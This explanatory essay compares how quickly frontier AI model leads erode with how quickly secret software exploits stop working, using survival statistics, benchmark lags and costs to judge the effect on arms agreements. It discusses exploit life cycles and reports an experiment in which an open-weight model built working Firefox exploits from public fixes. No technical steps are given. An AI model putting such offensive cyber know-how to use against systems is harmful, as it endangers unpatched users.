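# How fast frontier AI leads decay compared with cyber exploits, and what that does to agreements

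## What it means for an advantage to decay

A technological advantage decays when it loses value over time even though its holder has not given it up. The developer or state with the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) model holds such an advantage, since rivals have usually matched the leading model within months. So does a state that knows of a secret flaw in widely used software, because it can use the flaw to break into other people's computers only until the software's maker repairs it. *A Matter of Time*, by the political scientist Max Smeets, argues that cyberweapons' "temporary ability to cause harm or damage" makes them different from other weapons in kind as well as in degree.

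How fast an advantage decays affects what its holder can gain from an agreement that limits it. Decay can mean two different kinds of loss. A cyber exploit stops working once the flaw it relies on is repaired, whereas an AI model that has been overtaken works as well as before but no longer gives its holder a lead.

### Models and exploits

An AI model today consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer sets by training the model on data. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached at a given date. A model therefore leaves the frontier when better ones appear, even if it hasn't changed.

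The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 evaluation by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), a developer that publishes its weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or withdraw the model. It cannot recover those powers later, because other people can strip out the safeguards and pass on copies.

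A developer can publish a model's weights without explaining how it was trained. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, counted 16 notable open releases in a review with data to September 2026, and none included the training-data information required by the usual definition of open-source AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Not everyone who downloads a model can run it, either. The files of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and the model needs at least eight top-end processors.

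All large programs contain mistakes, or bugs. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart (2017), cites estimates of 3 to 20 bugs per thousand lines of code before thorough review. A vulnerability is a bug that creates a security weakness. An exploit is code that uses a vulnerability to make a system do something its owner did not permit. Many vulnerabilities never yield a useful exploit, because no path leads from the flaw to a part of the program that an attacker cares about. An exploit only provides access. A separate program, the implant, keeps that access open and does the spying or the damage.

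A patch is the software maker's repair. A vulnerability with no publicly released fix is a zero-day, named for the number of days the maker has known about it. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that used four zero-days in Microsoft software to attack Iran's nuclear programme.

A patch protects only the machines that have received it. Ablon and Bogart point out that attackers need zero-days for targets that update promptly but can use long-known flaws against everyone else. The delay between a fix's publication and its arrival on users' machines can even help attackers, who can use the fix to find the flaw. *Open-weight models*, a list of findings by Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures AI progress, includes an October 2026 experiment on this delay. The researchers used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on Firefox fixes that were public but had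 not yet reached users. The model turned the fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

### Expiry and being matched

Suppose a state holds a single exploit for the mail server of a rival's foreign ministry. The software's maker finds the flaw and issues a patch, which the ministry installs the same evening. This loss is expiry, meaning that the state still has its exploit and its programmers, but the exploit no longer works on that server. The state can still use it against organisations that have not updated. An undiscovered implant that it placed in the ministry earlier may also keep working, because the patch fixes the flaw but does not remove implants. To break in again, the state needs another vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart found that developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit once they had a suitable flaw, and people in the trade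 told them that finding the flaw generally takes longer.

Now suppose a laboratory sells access to the best model in the world, and a competitor publishes an open-weight model that equals it on every test. The laboratory's model works as well as it did before, so the laboratory can still serve its customers, use the model in its own research and train a successor. But it can no longer charge for something that nobody else offers, or decide who gets the capability. An advantage is matched in this way when others gain an equivalent and the original still works.

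Something close to the second case happened in June 2026. On AISI's narrow tests of hacking skill, Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic had released in February. Opus 4.6 was no worse at hacking in June than in February, but it was now the more expensive option. On tasks that both models solved every time, it cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2. Developers of open models face price pressure too, because almost any cloud company can sell access to a model whose weights are public. In July 2026, DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, charged $0.28 per million tokens (the units of text used for billing) for one of its own open models, while the cheapest outside seller charged $0.18, according to the Hindustan Times article *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*.

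Exploits can suffer both losses. A rival service may find the same vulnerability and keep it secret, leaving two states with working exploits, possibly without knowing about each other. Ablon and Bogart measured how long flaws stayed out of public view. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that this does not fully show how often adversaries find the same flaws and keep them secret, which is what critics of secrecy most want to know. A matched exploit is also more likely to expire, because careless use by either holder can reveal the flaw and leave both without a working exploit.

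An exploit can also expire without anyone discovering the vulnerability it relies on. Programmers sometimes rewrite software for unrelated reasons and remove a vulnerability they never knew about. The exploit then fails on the new version but still works on the old one. Ablon and Bogart call such vulnerabilities "quasi-alive".

### Lead, lag and tenure

A lead is the capability advantage that the strongest model, or its owner, has over a specific rival. It can be measured in points on a test or in time. Lag is the time between a leading model reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it. Tenure is how long a model holds first place before another passes it.

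Tenure and lag can differ widely in the same market. In the invented example below, three laboratories lead in turn with closed models called Alder, Birch and Cedar, and a fourth laboratory follows with open-weight models.

| Model | Score | Takes first place | Loses first place | Follower reaches the same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 150 | 1 January | 5 February | 1 July |
| Birch | 152 | 5 February | 12 March | 5 August |
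| Cedar | 154 | 12 March | 16 April | 12 September |

Each model's tenure in first place is five weeks, and the follower's lag is always six months. Alder's owner loses first place at the beginning of February, but nobody can download an equivalent of Alder until July. The five weeks matter more to the owner if it mainly wants to attract customers who insist on the best model. A government worried about criminals running a model without safeguards would look at the six months. Because the laboratory that built Birch needed only five weeks to pass Alder, a statement about a lead means little unless the rival is specified.

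The real record is similar. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score per model, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On its figures, first place passed to a new model five times between Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, twice after fourteen days. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released that April, reached a level that Gemini 3 Pro had passed five months earlier. The exact order at the top is uncertain, because successive leaders scored less than two points apart and Epoch's confidence interval for each is more than ten points wide.

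Lag measures how long ago a closed model reached an open-weight model's score, rather than how long the open-weight model will take to match the best closed one. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the simplest form of the calculation. The lag of an open-weight model with score S and release date D is D − T, where T is the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or more. By this method, GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.4 by 3.4 months. The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, already scored 60.

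Open developers took 3.4 months to reach 51, but that does not show how long the remaining nine points will take, which depends on how hard those points are to gain and on what the follower can copy or afford. A leader who uses a past lag as a forecast is assuming that the next gains will be about as hard to match as the last ones. AISI gives the same warning about its own figures, which do not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large jumps in hacking ability that the newest closed models have made.

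### Survival curves, hazard rates and half-lives

The loss of an exploit is an event with a date, like a death or a machine failure. The standard statistical tool for such events is the survival curve, which shows the share of items still surviving at each age. Ablon and Bogart drew one for 127 exploits, counting an exploit as dead once the vulnerability behind it became public, and the curve fell to one half at 5.07 years. Many of the exploits were still secret when the data ended. The method counts each of these as a survivor only until the researchers could no longer observe it.

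The hazard rate is the chance that an item which has survived to the start of a period fails during that period. It can rise with age, as it does for people, or fall, as it does for products whose faults show up early. Ablon and Bogart judged that a constant hazard suited their data best. In that case the share surviving to time *t* is

S(t) = e^(−t/m),

where *m* is the mean lifetime. They estimated *m* at 6.90 years. The chance of losing any one exploit within a year is then 1 − e^(−1/6.90), or about 13.5 per cent.

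The half-life is the time in which half of a stock disappears. With a constant hazard, it equals *m* times the natural logarithm of 2, here about 4.8 years. The 5.07 years above is slightly longer because it comes directly from the observed curve rather than from this smooth formula. The mean is longer than both because a minority of exploits last a very long time and raise the average.

If the hazard is constant, an exploit that has survived for five years is just as likely to fail in the coming year as one found yesterday, so the holder can't use an exploit's age to predict how much longer it will last.

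AI leads probably do not behave like this. In the invented example, the follower always catches up at exactly six months, so a survival curve for the lead would stay at 100 per cent for half a year and then drop to zero. A half-life would describe that curve badly. Real followers vary in how long they take, so the curve would fall more gradually. Still, a laboratory that has led a steady follower for five months has good reason to expect it to catch up soon, while the owner of a five-year-old exploit cannot use its age in the same way to predict when the advantage will end.

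### Why the speed matters to an arms agreement

Weapons agreements take a long time to negotiate and then stay in force for longer. The United States and the Soviet Union opened the SALT I talks in November 1969 and, in May 1972, signed an interim agreement that roughly froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. Such a freeze depends on weapons changing slowly. The silos the two sides were bargaining about in 1972 were mostly the ones they had in 1969.

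A frontier AI lead and a stock of cyber exploits can be compared over a similar timetable of two years of talks followed by an agreement that lasts five years. At a hazard of 13.5 per cent a year, a state that stopped collecting new exploits when the talks opened would lose about a quarter of its stock by the signing and nearly two-thirds by the end of the agreement. It would therefore still have most of its original stock to bargain over throughout the talks.

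Suppose an agreement on AI models takes two years to negotiate, and the follower is six months behind the leader. The follower would match the leader's opening-day model a year and a half before anyone signed. The leader might still be six months ahead at the signing because it had newer models. But if the agreement capped models at the level the leader held when talks began, the follower would also be above the cap by then, and both parties would have to give up models they already had.

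## How long a secret exploit keeps working

The loss rate of 13.5 per cent a year is based on exploits from a single research group. RAND researchers who later studied the question for the US Marine Corps estimated lifespans about a tenth as long. Much of the gap is due to different definitions of when an exploit's life starts and what ends it.

### From discovery to the last unpatched machine

A programmer introduces the flaw, usually by accident, and it can sit in the software for years before anyone notices. Some researchers look for flaws with fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input until it crashes, while others read the code by hand. Whoever finds the flaw traces any crash to its cause, learns to trigger the flaw reliably and builds the exploit. Many exploits need several flaws chained together. If someone discloses one of them, the exploit fails, although its owner can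 sometimes revive it by substituting another flaw, as Ablon and Bogart point out.

A finished exploit may then sit unused for a time. One team told Ablon and Bogart that 99 per cent of its exploits went to customers, while another said about half of its own did.

Using an exploit puts it at risk, but it can keep working until the defender has noticed the attack, worked out which vulnerability the attacker used, analysed the weapon so that others can recognise it, and written and installed a patch. According to *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, the attacker can reuse the weapon during this interval, even against the same target. Attackers can lengthen the interval by disguising the code or making it hard to remove.

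Some targets stay vulnerable long after a patch comes out. Organisations often test patches before installing them, because a repair to one program can break another. Ablon and Bogart cite a 2015 count of nearly a million machines still carrying Conficker, a self-spreading program, six years after its discovery and the release of a patch.

An exploit can also stop working before anyone uses it. Another researcher may report the flaw, the exploit's owner may disclose it, or the software's maker may remove it in a routine revision. Occasionally a revision makes a flaw exploitable instead. One flaw in Ablon and Bogart's data was useless to an attacker in the 32-bit version of a system but became exploitable when the 64-bit version came out. It lasted more than five years before a patch removed it.

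### Why some cyberweapons outlast others

Smeets sets out six propositions about why some cyberweapons last longer than others. They cover the type of vulnerability, the means of access to the target, the payload (the code that does the damage), and the characteristics of the attacker and the defender.

The type of vulnerability could affect how long an exploit works. Hardware flaws, for example, may stay hidden because engineers test a chip mainly for its intended functions and cannot check for every other possible weakness. The attacker's skill and restraint matter too. Smeets cites the Equation Group, hackers with ties to America's National Security Agency (NSA), who stayed hidden for 14 years and built a self-destruct mechanism into their tools. An exploit also works longer against an organisation that takes months to install patches than against one that installs them overnight.

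Smeets wanted to explain these differences and did not estimate average lifetimes. For those, the best evidence is still Ablon and Bogart's.

### One group's exploits, 2002 to 2016

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits from a private research group, which they gave the pseudonym BUSBY. Some of its members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products, so Ablon and Bogart treated its exploits as a proxy for what a capable state might hold. The status of the exploits as of March 2016 was as follows.

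| What had happened to the vulnerability | Exploits |
|---|---|
| Still secret, in software that its maker maintained | 66 |
| Still secret, in software that its maker no longer updated | 13 |
| Others found it, and a security patch or advisory followed | 69 |
| Others described it publicly without presenting it as a security flaw | 6 |
| BUSBY disclosed it | 8 |
| A code revision removed it from the current version | 21 |
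| Uncertain | 24 |

Exploit developers told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because code revisions remove the vulnerability, and fewer because someone else finds it. BUSBY's records show the opposite pattern, with outsiders finding 75 of the vulnerabilities and revisions removing 21, although the uncertain cases could narrow the gap. None of the developers believed that a customer's use had exposed an exploit, but they had little way of knowing, because customers rarely told them when or how they used one.

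The survival analysis covered the 127 exploits that had a recorded discovery date and were either still secret in maintained software or made public by others. The mean life of 6.9 years therefore excludes the 21 exploits lost to code revision, so a state that needs access to the latest version of a program should expect a shorter useful life. But Ablon and Bogart also excluded the 13 exploits for abandoned software, which will probably never be patched. BUSBY withheld another 20 to 30 exploits, mostly recent ones, because of continuing operations.

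The 95 per cent confidence interval for the mean runs from 5.39 to 8.84 years. This interval shows only how precisely Ablon and Bogart estimated the average, though their summary describes it as how long "any given exploit" is likely to live. The lifespans of individual exploits vary much more. A quarter of the exploits were dead by 1.51 years, and a quarter were still alive after 9.53 years.

These quartiles also provide a check on the constant hazard that Ablon and Bogart assumed. With a mean of 6.9 years, the time by which a share *p* has died is

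t = −6.9 × ln(1 − p).

The formula predicts that a quarter of exploits will be dead by 2.0 years and three-quarters by 9.6 years. The second prediction is almost exactly right, but Ablon and Bogart found that a quarter were already dead at 1.51 years, about six months earlier than predicted. The formula gives 20 per cent dead at that point. The observed yearly risk of an exploit dying was about 17 per cent until then, and about 11 per cent from then until the median at 5.07 years.

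A new exploit may therefore be somewhat less safe than one that has already survived for eighteen months. The evidence is weak, because the smooth curve stays within the confidence band around the observed one. Such a difference would make sense if the flaws that are easiest to find disappear first and leave the harder ones.

Exploits that BUSBY bought from outsiders failed much sooner. Of the nine it bought, code revision broke two, and the other seven became public after an average of 521 days (1.4 years). Seven is too few for a reliable average, and five of the nine were bought in 2014 or later, too recently to have lasted long by March 2016. Still, all five had failed by then. If exploits failed at a constant rate and lasted 6.9 years on average, each would have had only about a one-in-four chance of failing that soon. Resale could be part of the explanation, since another research team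 told Ablon and Bogart that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties.

Ablon and Bogart found no feature that reliably identified long-lived exploits. Lifespan did not differ to a statistically significant degree by type of vulnerability, platform, open or closed source code, or class of exploit. Exploits for Linux had an estimated mean life of 8.6 years, compared with 6.4 for Windows, but both estimates were very uncertain. These results don't support the part of Smeets's explanation that concerns the type of vulnerability, but they don't refute it either, because dividing 127 exploits into so many groups left few in each that had reached the end of their life.

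### How often other people find the same flaw

A collision occurs when others find and disclose a vulnerability that someone holds in secret. Ablon and Bogart calculated the collision rate by dividing their data into fixed periods, counting the vulnerabilities that became public in each, and removing those before the next period. Over the whole 14 years, about 40 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public. The median rate was 5.76 per cent for one-year periods and 0.87 per cent for 90-day periods.

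Four quarters at 0.87 per cent add up to less than 5.76 per cent because the median understates losses that come in bursts. Many short periods had no exploit deaths, and the median for 30-day periods was zero. Bursts are likely because disclosing one flaw often leads to the discovery of others. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that once somebody discloses a flaw, many others search the surrounding code for more, so a holder can lose several related exploits after one disclosure.

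The yearly collision rate is also well below the 13.5 per cent loss rate from the same data. The collision calculation used a median and included exploits that the survival analysis excluded, such as those that code revisions had removed. A holder of 20 exploits would expect to lose about one a year at the lower rate and nearly three at the higher. The higher rate better suits a state whose exploits all target current, maintained software.

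Other researchers reported more overlap. In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. They counted a flaw as rediscovered when two parties had reported it independently. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7 per cent, compared with earlier estimates of 1 to 9 per cent. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android.

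Those figures are corrected. In *What You See Is What You Get*, published the same month the paper first appeared, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes. They and Morris had relied on duplicate labels in Chrome's bug database, but many of those labels marked reports generated by Google's own testing software or repeated reports from one person. The revision lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points each.

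RAND's 5.76 per cent and the 12.7 per cent from Herr and colleagues can't be compared directly because they measure different things. RAND's collision rate is the share of a stock of secret flaws that becomes public in a year. Herr and colleagues measured the share of reported flaws that more than one party reported, over no fixed period. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Few people have reason to report a flaw again once the maker has fixed it, whereas a secret flaw can be rediscovered for years.

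The searchers and the flaws also differed. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had chosen to report, often in products whose vendors pay for reports, which attracts many searchers. BUSBY looked for flaws that would make good exploits and kept them secret. Groups like it often audit code by hand and find flaws that fuzzers miss. Public researchers who use similar tools on the same popular products will find the same flaws as one another more often than they find the same flaws as a group like BUSBY.

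Two parties can find even a well-hidden flaw at almost the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for three years until a Google researcher and a Finnish security firm found it independently within days of each other. Lawfare's *Rediscovering Vulnerabilities* suggests that some vulnerabilities need replacing far sooner than others, but holders still find it hard to tell from the available data which of theirs will last.

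None of these rates measures how often adversaries secretly hold the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart used overlap with public discoveries as a substitute, which they called a weak assumption. The Shadow Brokers' leak of NSA exploits provides a little direct evidence. Herr and colleagues note that someone else had already found and used one of the five serious vulnerabilities in the leak, which would imply a rate of 20 per cent. They advise scepticism about that figure because outsiders do not know what share of the NSA's stock was leaked.

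### What it costs to keep five weapons working

The Marine Corps needed to know how long vulnerabilities last so it could plan a budget. In *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, Tierney, Wilson and colleagues collected 233 vulnerabilities from 2014 to 2022 and sorted them by the kind of product affected.

| Product | Vulnerabilities | Median life (days) | Mean life (days) | Longest (days) |
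|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise IT infrastructure | 10 | 510 | 1,115 | 3,011 |
| Home and other non-enterprise IT infrastructure | 8 | 1,169 | 1,078 | 1,761 |
| Enterprise cybersecurity | 9 | 179 | 516 | 2,725 |
| Industrial control systems | 8 | 167 | 268 | 610 |
| Internet services and websites | 4 | 160 | 182 | 358 |
| Desktop operating systems | 60 | 82 | 165 | 3,390 |
| Mobiles and smartphones | 20 | 91 | 132 | 491 |
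| Desktop software | 98 | 63 | 126 | 650 |
| Web development software | 16 | 58 | 73 | 245 |

Weighting each category by its size gives an overall mean lifetime of about 229 days, compared with 2,521 days in the 2017 study. If exploits were lost at a constant rate, a state that stopped acquiring them at the start of two years of arms talks would have about 4 per cent of its stock left at the signing under the 229-day Marine Corps figure, and about three-quarters under the 2017 figure.

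Much of the difference comes from the method. BUSBY's records included the date its researchers found each flaw. Tierney and colleagues had no such date, and usually nobody knows when a flaw first entered the code, so they measured from the last major release before the flaw's discovery to the release of the patch. If a flaw had survived five major releases, they counted only the time since the last one. The method can also overstate the time, because an attacker may not have found the flaw until long after that release.

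The sample lowers the measured lifetimes further. It contains only flaws that somebody found and patched, so it excludes any exploit that was still secret in 2022. Ablon and Bogart included exploits that were still secret. Of the 233 flaws, 171 also came from a Google list of zero-days that were detected after attackers had used them. The Marine Corps figures are therefore closer to the life of an exploit that gets used and caught, while the 2017 figures suit exploits that their owner mostly keeps in reserve.

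Flaws in IT infrastructure, such as routers and mail servers, lasted significantly longer on average than those in almost every other category. This fits Smeets's view that the defender matters, since many owners of such equipment are slow to replace or update it. But only 18 flaws are in the two infrastructure categories. Their lifetimes are also measured from a major release, so they may be long partly because the makers rarely issue one.

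For the budget, Tierney and colleagues simulated a programme that acquires 20 items a year for five years, for a total of 75 exploits, 15 implants and 10 payloads. The goal was to have at least five items, of any type, working at all times. They took prices from the public offers of Zerodium, a company that buys exploits. An exploit cost between about $630,000 and $1.9 million depending on its complexity, an implant four times as much and a payload three-quarters as much.

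The programme cost between $125 million and $375 million over the five years. In a harsher case, each complex item lasted only until the next minor software update, which came every 20 days on average for phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems. The programme then needed 200 items to meet its goal and cost about $625 million.

The simulated programme needed a hundred items to keep at least five weapons working because its purchases arrived in yearly rounds. At 20 acquisitions a year and an average life of 229 days, about 12 items would be working at a typical moment, but the number rose after each round and fell until the next, and the programme had to meet its minimum at the low points.

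The model probably makes lifetimes vary too little. Tierney and colleagues drew them from a bell curve around each category's mean, with a standard deviation of one-third of that mean. For desktop software, this means only about 7 per cent of items would fail within 63 days, whereas half of the real vulnerabilities in that category did. The model also gives implants the same lifetimes as exploits, although an implant inside a network can outlive the flaw that let it in. These errors work in opposite directions, and Tierney and colleagues describe their prices as rough orders of magnitude.

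The lifetime assumption has a larger effect than either. To keep an average of five exploits working, a state would need a replacement about every 17 months if their mean life is 6.9 years, or about every six and a half weeks if it is 229 days.

Smeets argues that because exploits are short-lived, cyber programmes need a different funding structure from conventional weapons. The newest American nuclear weapons were about 25 years old when he wrote, whereas a cyber programme has to keep paying for replacements to maintain the same capability. Even the cheapest case in the Marine Corps model supports him on this.

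Smeets also argues that great powers benefit from cyberweapons being short-lived. A large state can employ enough researchers to replace lost exploits across many kinds of software, while a small one may lose its only way into an important target. Cost is not much of a barrier to a modest arsenal, though. The main Marine Corps scenarios cost between $25 million and $75 million a year, and Ablon and Bogart concluded that any serious attacker can get an affordable zero-day for almost any target. Great powers probably gain more from covering many targets at once than from having more money, and that advantage shrinks if exploits last for seven years.

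He also claims that exploits' short lives change states' incentives to cooperate on offensive operations. The effect could go either way, because a state gives up less by sharing an exploit that will soon stop working, but every partner who uses it adds to the risk of exposure. Buyers in Ablon and Bogart's interviews generally demanded exclusive rights, which suggests that the fear of exposure often matters more.

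### AI bug-finding and the older figures

All of these lifetimes come from data that end in 2022 or earlier. AI models that search code cheaply could shorten them by finding deep flaws that once required a skilled person to read the code by hand. Collisions could also become more common if rivals run similar models on the same software, since searchers who share a technique tend to find the same flaws. If AI doubled the hazard rate in the 2017 study, the half-life of a stock of exploits would fall from 4.8 years to 2.4. Epoch AI's Firefox experiment covered only the time after a fix is public, so it doesn't show how long an unreported flaw now stays secret.

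## How long a leading AI model stays ahead

Researchers have to estimate from test scores when one AI model becomes as capable as another, because no date marks that moment the way a release date marks a software patch. Their estimates of how far open-weight models trailed the leading closed models in 2026 range from about four months to about ten. The estimates differ mostly because researchers use different tests and define catching up differently.

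### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A benchmark is a set of tasks on which each model gets a score, such as the share it solves. A single benchmark is useful for comparing models only for a while, because nearly all models fail it when it is new and nearly all pass it a few years later. The ECI combines more than 50 easy and hard benchmarks to compare models released years apart.

Epoch AI treats each model as having a capability, C, and each benchmark as having a difficulty, D, and a slope, *a*. The expected score is an S-shaped (logistic) function of capability:

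score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI then finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the recorded scores. This works because many models have scores on the same tests.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model with an ECI of 150 would score 50 per cent on it, and a model with an ECI of 158 would score 83 per cent. On an older benchmark with the same slope but a difficulty of 120, both would score above 99 per cent, so their scores would be too close to tell the models apart.

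Epoch AI set the index's scale arbitrarily, giving Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150, so differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. When the index launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon published by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would take. By that rule, a model eight points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

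A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI refits the whole index as new results come in, so an old model's score can shift even if nobody has retested it.

### How far open-weight models trail

In May 2026 Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind the frontier on each day from 1 January to 28 May. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and counted how long the frontier had been clearly better. This lag grows by one day every day and falls only when somebody releases a stronger open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in points averaged 8, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

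In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the gap had averaged three months and 7 points since January 2023. The rise from three months to four may not be real, because the detailed October estimate was 3.5 months, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, which includes four. In October Epoch AI also averaged across score levels instead of days, so a level that open developers took a year to reach counted the same as one they reached in weeks.

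The lag between open and closed models has varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 matched GPT-4 about 14 months after GPT-4's release, whereas Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in July 2024, was level with the best closed model for seven weeks, until OpenAI's next release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, cites outside data that put the lag at four to eight months.

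Most home computers cannot run the largest open-weight models, but in August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics processor match frontier performance within a year. A government worried about misuse therefore has to plan for well-funded organisations running an equivalent of today's best model after some months, and for hobbyists with powerful desktop computers doing so within about a year.

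### Why 8 points come out as four months

The two figures for 2026 seem to contradict each other. The frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that speed, 8 points take

8 ÷ 14 × 12 = 6.9 months,

yet the stated lag is four.

The explanation lies in what "not clearly better" means. Benchmark results are noisy, so Epoch AI re-estimated the index many times, each time on a random resample of the scores. It counted an open-weight model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of these runs. A model that is probably worse can pass that test. The gap in points is the difference between the two best estimates, with no allowance for noise.

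When Epoch AI required the open-weight model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose from four months to six. The rest of the discrepancy is within the margin of error, because the 90 per cent interval for the gap runs from 7 to 11 points and a 7-point gap corresponds to a lag of six months.

Treating small score differences as ties can greatly shorten the measured lag. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026 with a score of 151.6, trailed Gemini 3 Pro by five months. If models up to 2.6 points above it counted as tied, it would also be level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, and the first clearly better model would be one released on 5 February 2026. The lag would then be less than two and a half months.

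An owner estimating when its lead will be gone should use six months rather than four, because at four months the data show only that the follower may have caught up.

### How long a model keeps first place

Tenures are much shorter than these lags. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of first place between February 2024 and June 2026, and the new leaders stayed there for a median of about seven weeks. These were the longest tenures since March 2023:

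| Model | Took first place | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

Successive leaders are so close that refitting the index can reverse their order. In the data behind the May lag estimate, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took first place on 19 February 2026 with 156.6 points. In the table behind the tenure figures, it scored 155.1, behind two models released two weeks earlier, so it never led. The news site ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by 161 points to 160, but in the tenure table GPT-5.5 Pro is ahead by 0.3 points. Epoch AI acknowledges that several tenures would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant changes.

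A model's time in first place also understates how long its developer stays ahead, because developers often overtake their own models. OpenAI's o3, o3-pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro led the index one after another. None led for more than 61 days, but OpenAI held first place for 216 days, from 16 April to 18 November 2025.

Frequent releases shorten each model's time in the lead, even if rivals are no closer than before. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the leading laboratories now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the period that included GPT-4. GPT-4 stayed at the top for so long partly because OpenAI chose to spend much of that period making it cheaper and faster instead of more capable.

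### How far Chinese developers trail American ones

For an agreement between governments, the lag between countries matters more than the lag between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with individual lags of 4 to 14 months.

That average is about twice the October estimate for open-weight models, even though Chinese developers now publish most of the best ones. This is partly because developers outside China, including Meta, made the strongest open-weight models until about mid-2024, so the open-weight average leaves out the period when China was furthest behind.

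The scores that Epoch AI published with its tenure figures allow a more recent estimate. The best Chinese model at the time was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, a closed model released on 19 May 2026 with 153.2 points. No American model had exactly that score. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 describes this as a general problem, because the frontier advances in jumps. Comparing the follower with the next frontier model above it makes the lag look too short, while using the next one below makes it look too long. scaling01 prefers to fit trend lines instead. Dividing the gap in points by the frontier's yearly gain roughly approximates this method.

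| Comparison for Qwen3.7-Max | American model used | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Next frontier model above | Gemini 3 Pro (153.4 points, 18 November 2025) | 6.0 months |
| Next frontier model below | GPT-5 Pro (150.5 points, 7 October 2025) | 7.4 months |
| Gap in points at 14 points a year | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.3 points, the leader in May) | 6.9 months |

The American lead was therefore between six and seven and a half months in May 2026, close to its average since 2023.

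The percentage gap between two models' scores doesn't show how long the follower will take to catch up. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), citing Stanford University's AI Index, puts the gap between the two countries' top models at 2.7 per cent. If the leading models gain only a few per cent on a test in half a year, a follower 2.7 per cent behind may still be months behind.

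### Catch-up times by era

Cloutier and colleagues think each benchmark suits only the period in which it was hard, so they built a separate index for each of three eras of language models: early scaling, reasoning (models that work through a problem step by step) and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era, they chose typical benchmarks, set the best result at 100 and averaged the scores. They then measured how long open-weight models took to match the era's early closed leaders.

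| Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | DeepSeek R1-0528 (May 2025) | 8.5 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 (April 2026) | 4.8 months |
| GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 6 months |

The two results for 2026 agree well with the stricter six-month lag on the ECI, even though they come from a different method and mostly different benchmarks.

Cloutier and colleagues also conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era. That claim is weaker, because it depends on which models mark the start of an era. The 8.5-month catch-up time is counted from September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI released the full o1 that December, and DeepSeek R1-0528 came within a point of it on the ECI only 5.3 months later. In the agent era, GPT-5.2 beat Claude Opus 4.5 on the benchmarks the paper uses, and matching it took six months. If the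 eras were counted from the full o1 and GPT-5.2, the catch-up time would rise slightly instead of halving.

### Why the real lag may be longer

Developers can train their models to do well on public benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that open-weight developers do this more aggressively, which would make their models look closer to the frontier than they are. Private benchmarks, whose tasks stay secret, are harder to train for.

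One comparison of closed and open-weight models measured the time from when the first closed model passed a given benchmark score to when the first open-weight model did. In 2026, this lag was roughly four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones.

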